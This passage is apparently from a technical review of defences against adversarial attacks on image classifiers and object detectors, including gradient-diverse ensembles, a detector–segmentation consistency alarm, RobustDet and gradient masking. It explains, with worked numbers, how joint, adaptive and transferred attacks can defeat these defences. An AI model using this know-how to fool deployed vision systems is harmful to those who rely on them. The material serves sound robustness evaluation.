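A defender can train several networks so that an attack on one has little effect on the others. Adam and colleagues more than halved the transfer rate of the iterated attack between pairs of LeNets by making the two networks' gradients perpendicular. Test accuracy fell only from about 99.1% to 99.0%. Making the gradients opposite increased transfer and reduced accuracy to about 98%.

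These attacks used the gradients of only one network in each pair. An attacker who knows about both can follow the average of their gradients. Adam and colleagues calculate that the attacker must then double the step to have the same effect on each network. But the average of two perpendicular gradients of length 1 has a length of only 0.71, so the doubled change is 1.41 times as long as the change needed to attack one network. If the limit is on the change to each pixel rather than on the length of the whole change, attacking both networks may not require a higher limit. For example, the gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are perpendicular because they involve different pixels, and the attacker can change all four pixels by the full amount. Adam and colleagues didn't test a joint attack on their trained pairs.

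Two networks' gradients can also be perpendicular on a clean image and become partly aligned during an attack. Suppose their losses are u + uv and v + uv, where u and v are changes to two pixel values and both start at 0. The initial gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack on the first network raises u to 1, which leaves the second network's loss at 0. But the gradients are now (1, 1) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.71. Another step of length 1 along the first network's gradient raises the second network's loss to about 1.9.

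A training penalty that makes networks' gradients differ only on clean images doesn't prevent the gradients from becoming similar as an attack changes the image. Smooth losses help because the gradients then stay different under larger changes to the image. TRS, an ensemble method from 2021, trains networks to have both smooth losses and different gradients.

To defend against background attacks, the penalty would also have to use gradients masked to the background, because the cosine between two networks' full gradients can be zero while their background gradients are well aligned. Adam and colleagues tested only small digit classifiers, so it is uncertain how well this kind of training would work for detectors.

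### Comparing the outputs of two models

Adam and colleagues suggested using a pair of networks as an alarm, which would treat an image as suspicious when the two outputs differ too much. Chen and colleagues built an alarm of this kind from an object detector and a segmentation model. They count two detections as a match if they have the same class and overlap by at least 0.5. The consistency score is

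C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and C_seg is the same share for the segmentation model. If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation model reports 8, and 6 match, then C_det is 0.6, C_seg is 0.75, and the score is 0.67. The alarm goes off when the score falls below a threshold.

The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving scenes, using 40-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. They measured how well the score separates clean from attacked images by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best. The alarm doesn't change either model's output, so its only drawbacks on clean images are false alarms and the computing needed for a second model.

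The alarm worked best when the two models had similar designs and backbones, even though attacks transferred strongly between them. Both models failed, but they reported different numbers of false objects, in different places and with different labels. When the backbones differed, the attack transferred less and the outputs stayed more consistent.

A second model with a different backbone is more likely to keep working during an attack, but disagreement between the two models is a less reliable alarm. Adversarial images made with the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN reduced the mAP of RetinaNet, a single-stage detector with the same type of backbone, from 28.7 to 2.2. They reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a Swin Transformer backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0.

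This strong transfer between detector types contrasts with the results of Li and colleagues, whose faint background patches hardly transferred between Faster R-CNN and SSD, even when both used the same backbone design. The attacks in the newer study were much stronger and also changed the objects themselves, but the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

Chen and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. One raised both models' losses together, and another also rewarded matching outputs. The table gives the results for a RetinaNet detector and a Mask R-CNN segmentation model.

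| Attack | Detector, mAP | Segmentation model, mAP | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding matching outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The strongest adaptive attack reduced the AUC to 0.95. Chen and colleagues consider this a good result for the defence, but say the attack's loss function could be improved.

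All of these digital attacks caused widespread errors, whereas a background attack might hide a single object. If the segmentation model finds eleven objects and the detector finds ten of them, with no other errors, the consistency score is 0.95, which is higher than the average of 0.91 for clean images in the table. If the attack hides the object from both models, the score is a perfect 1. The alarm is more sensitive in a scene with few objects. When one model finds two objects and the other finds only one of them, the score is 0.67. In a road test, the system raised an alarm for a printed stop sign that fooled the detector but not the segmentation model. However, the pattern was on the sign itself, and the attack did not target both models.

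### Adversarial training and hidden gradients

Adversarial training could in principle help against both background and transferred attacks, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues applied a related method, RobustDet, to Faster R-CNN. RobustDet adds a small network that classifies an image as clean or adversarial, and uses the result to set the mixture of filters in the detector.

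RobustDet raised mAP under a white-box attack from 0.18 to 6.2 but lowered clean mAP from 30.2 to 19.8. If clean and attacked mAP are weighted by how often each kind of image occurs, RobustDet raises the average only when more than 63% of images are adversarial. For small objects, clean mAP fell from 12.4 to 8.1, and attacked mAP rose from 0.07 to 2.4. Chen and colleagues, who tested RobustDet as a competitor to their own method, say that better training settings could improve these results. The attack changed the whole image at a large budget of 16/255, so RobustDet might help more against faint background perturbations.

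A rise in mAP under a white-box attack can also be misleading if the defence merely hides the gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the detector. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary white-box attack can't use it to choose a perturbation. But an attacker can use an undefended copy of the detector to find that brightening a certain pixel would help the attack. Raising that pixel from 0.44 to 0.46 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, so the rounding increases the perturbation from 0.02 to 0.1.

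This is a particular concern for PAD, because Zheng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the difficulty of optimising through the defence. A random process, like the one in DisPatch, can also disrupt an attack that computes only one gradient per step, so averaging gradients over many random runs is a fairer test.

Transferred attacks provide another check. If an attack made with a surrogate does more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box attack was poorly optimised, as it was for TOOD. For RobustDet, the check would be to run the images that reduced the ordinary Faster R-CNN to 0.18 mAP through the defended version. An mAP below 6.2 would show that the white-box test had overstated the defended model's robustness. Chen and colleagues reported only the results of new attacks made against the defended model.
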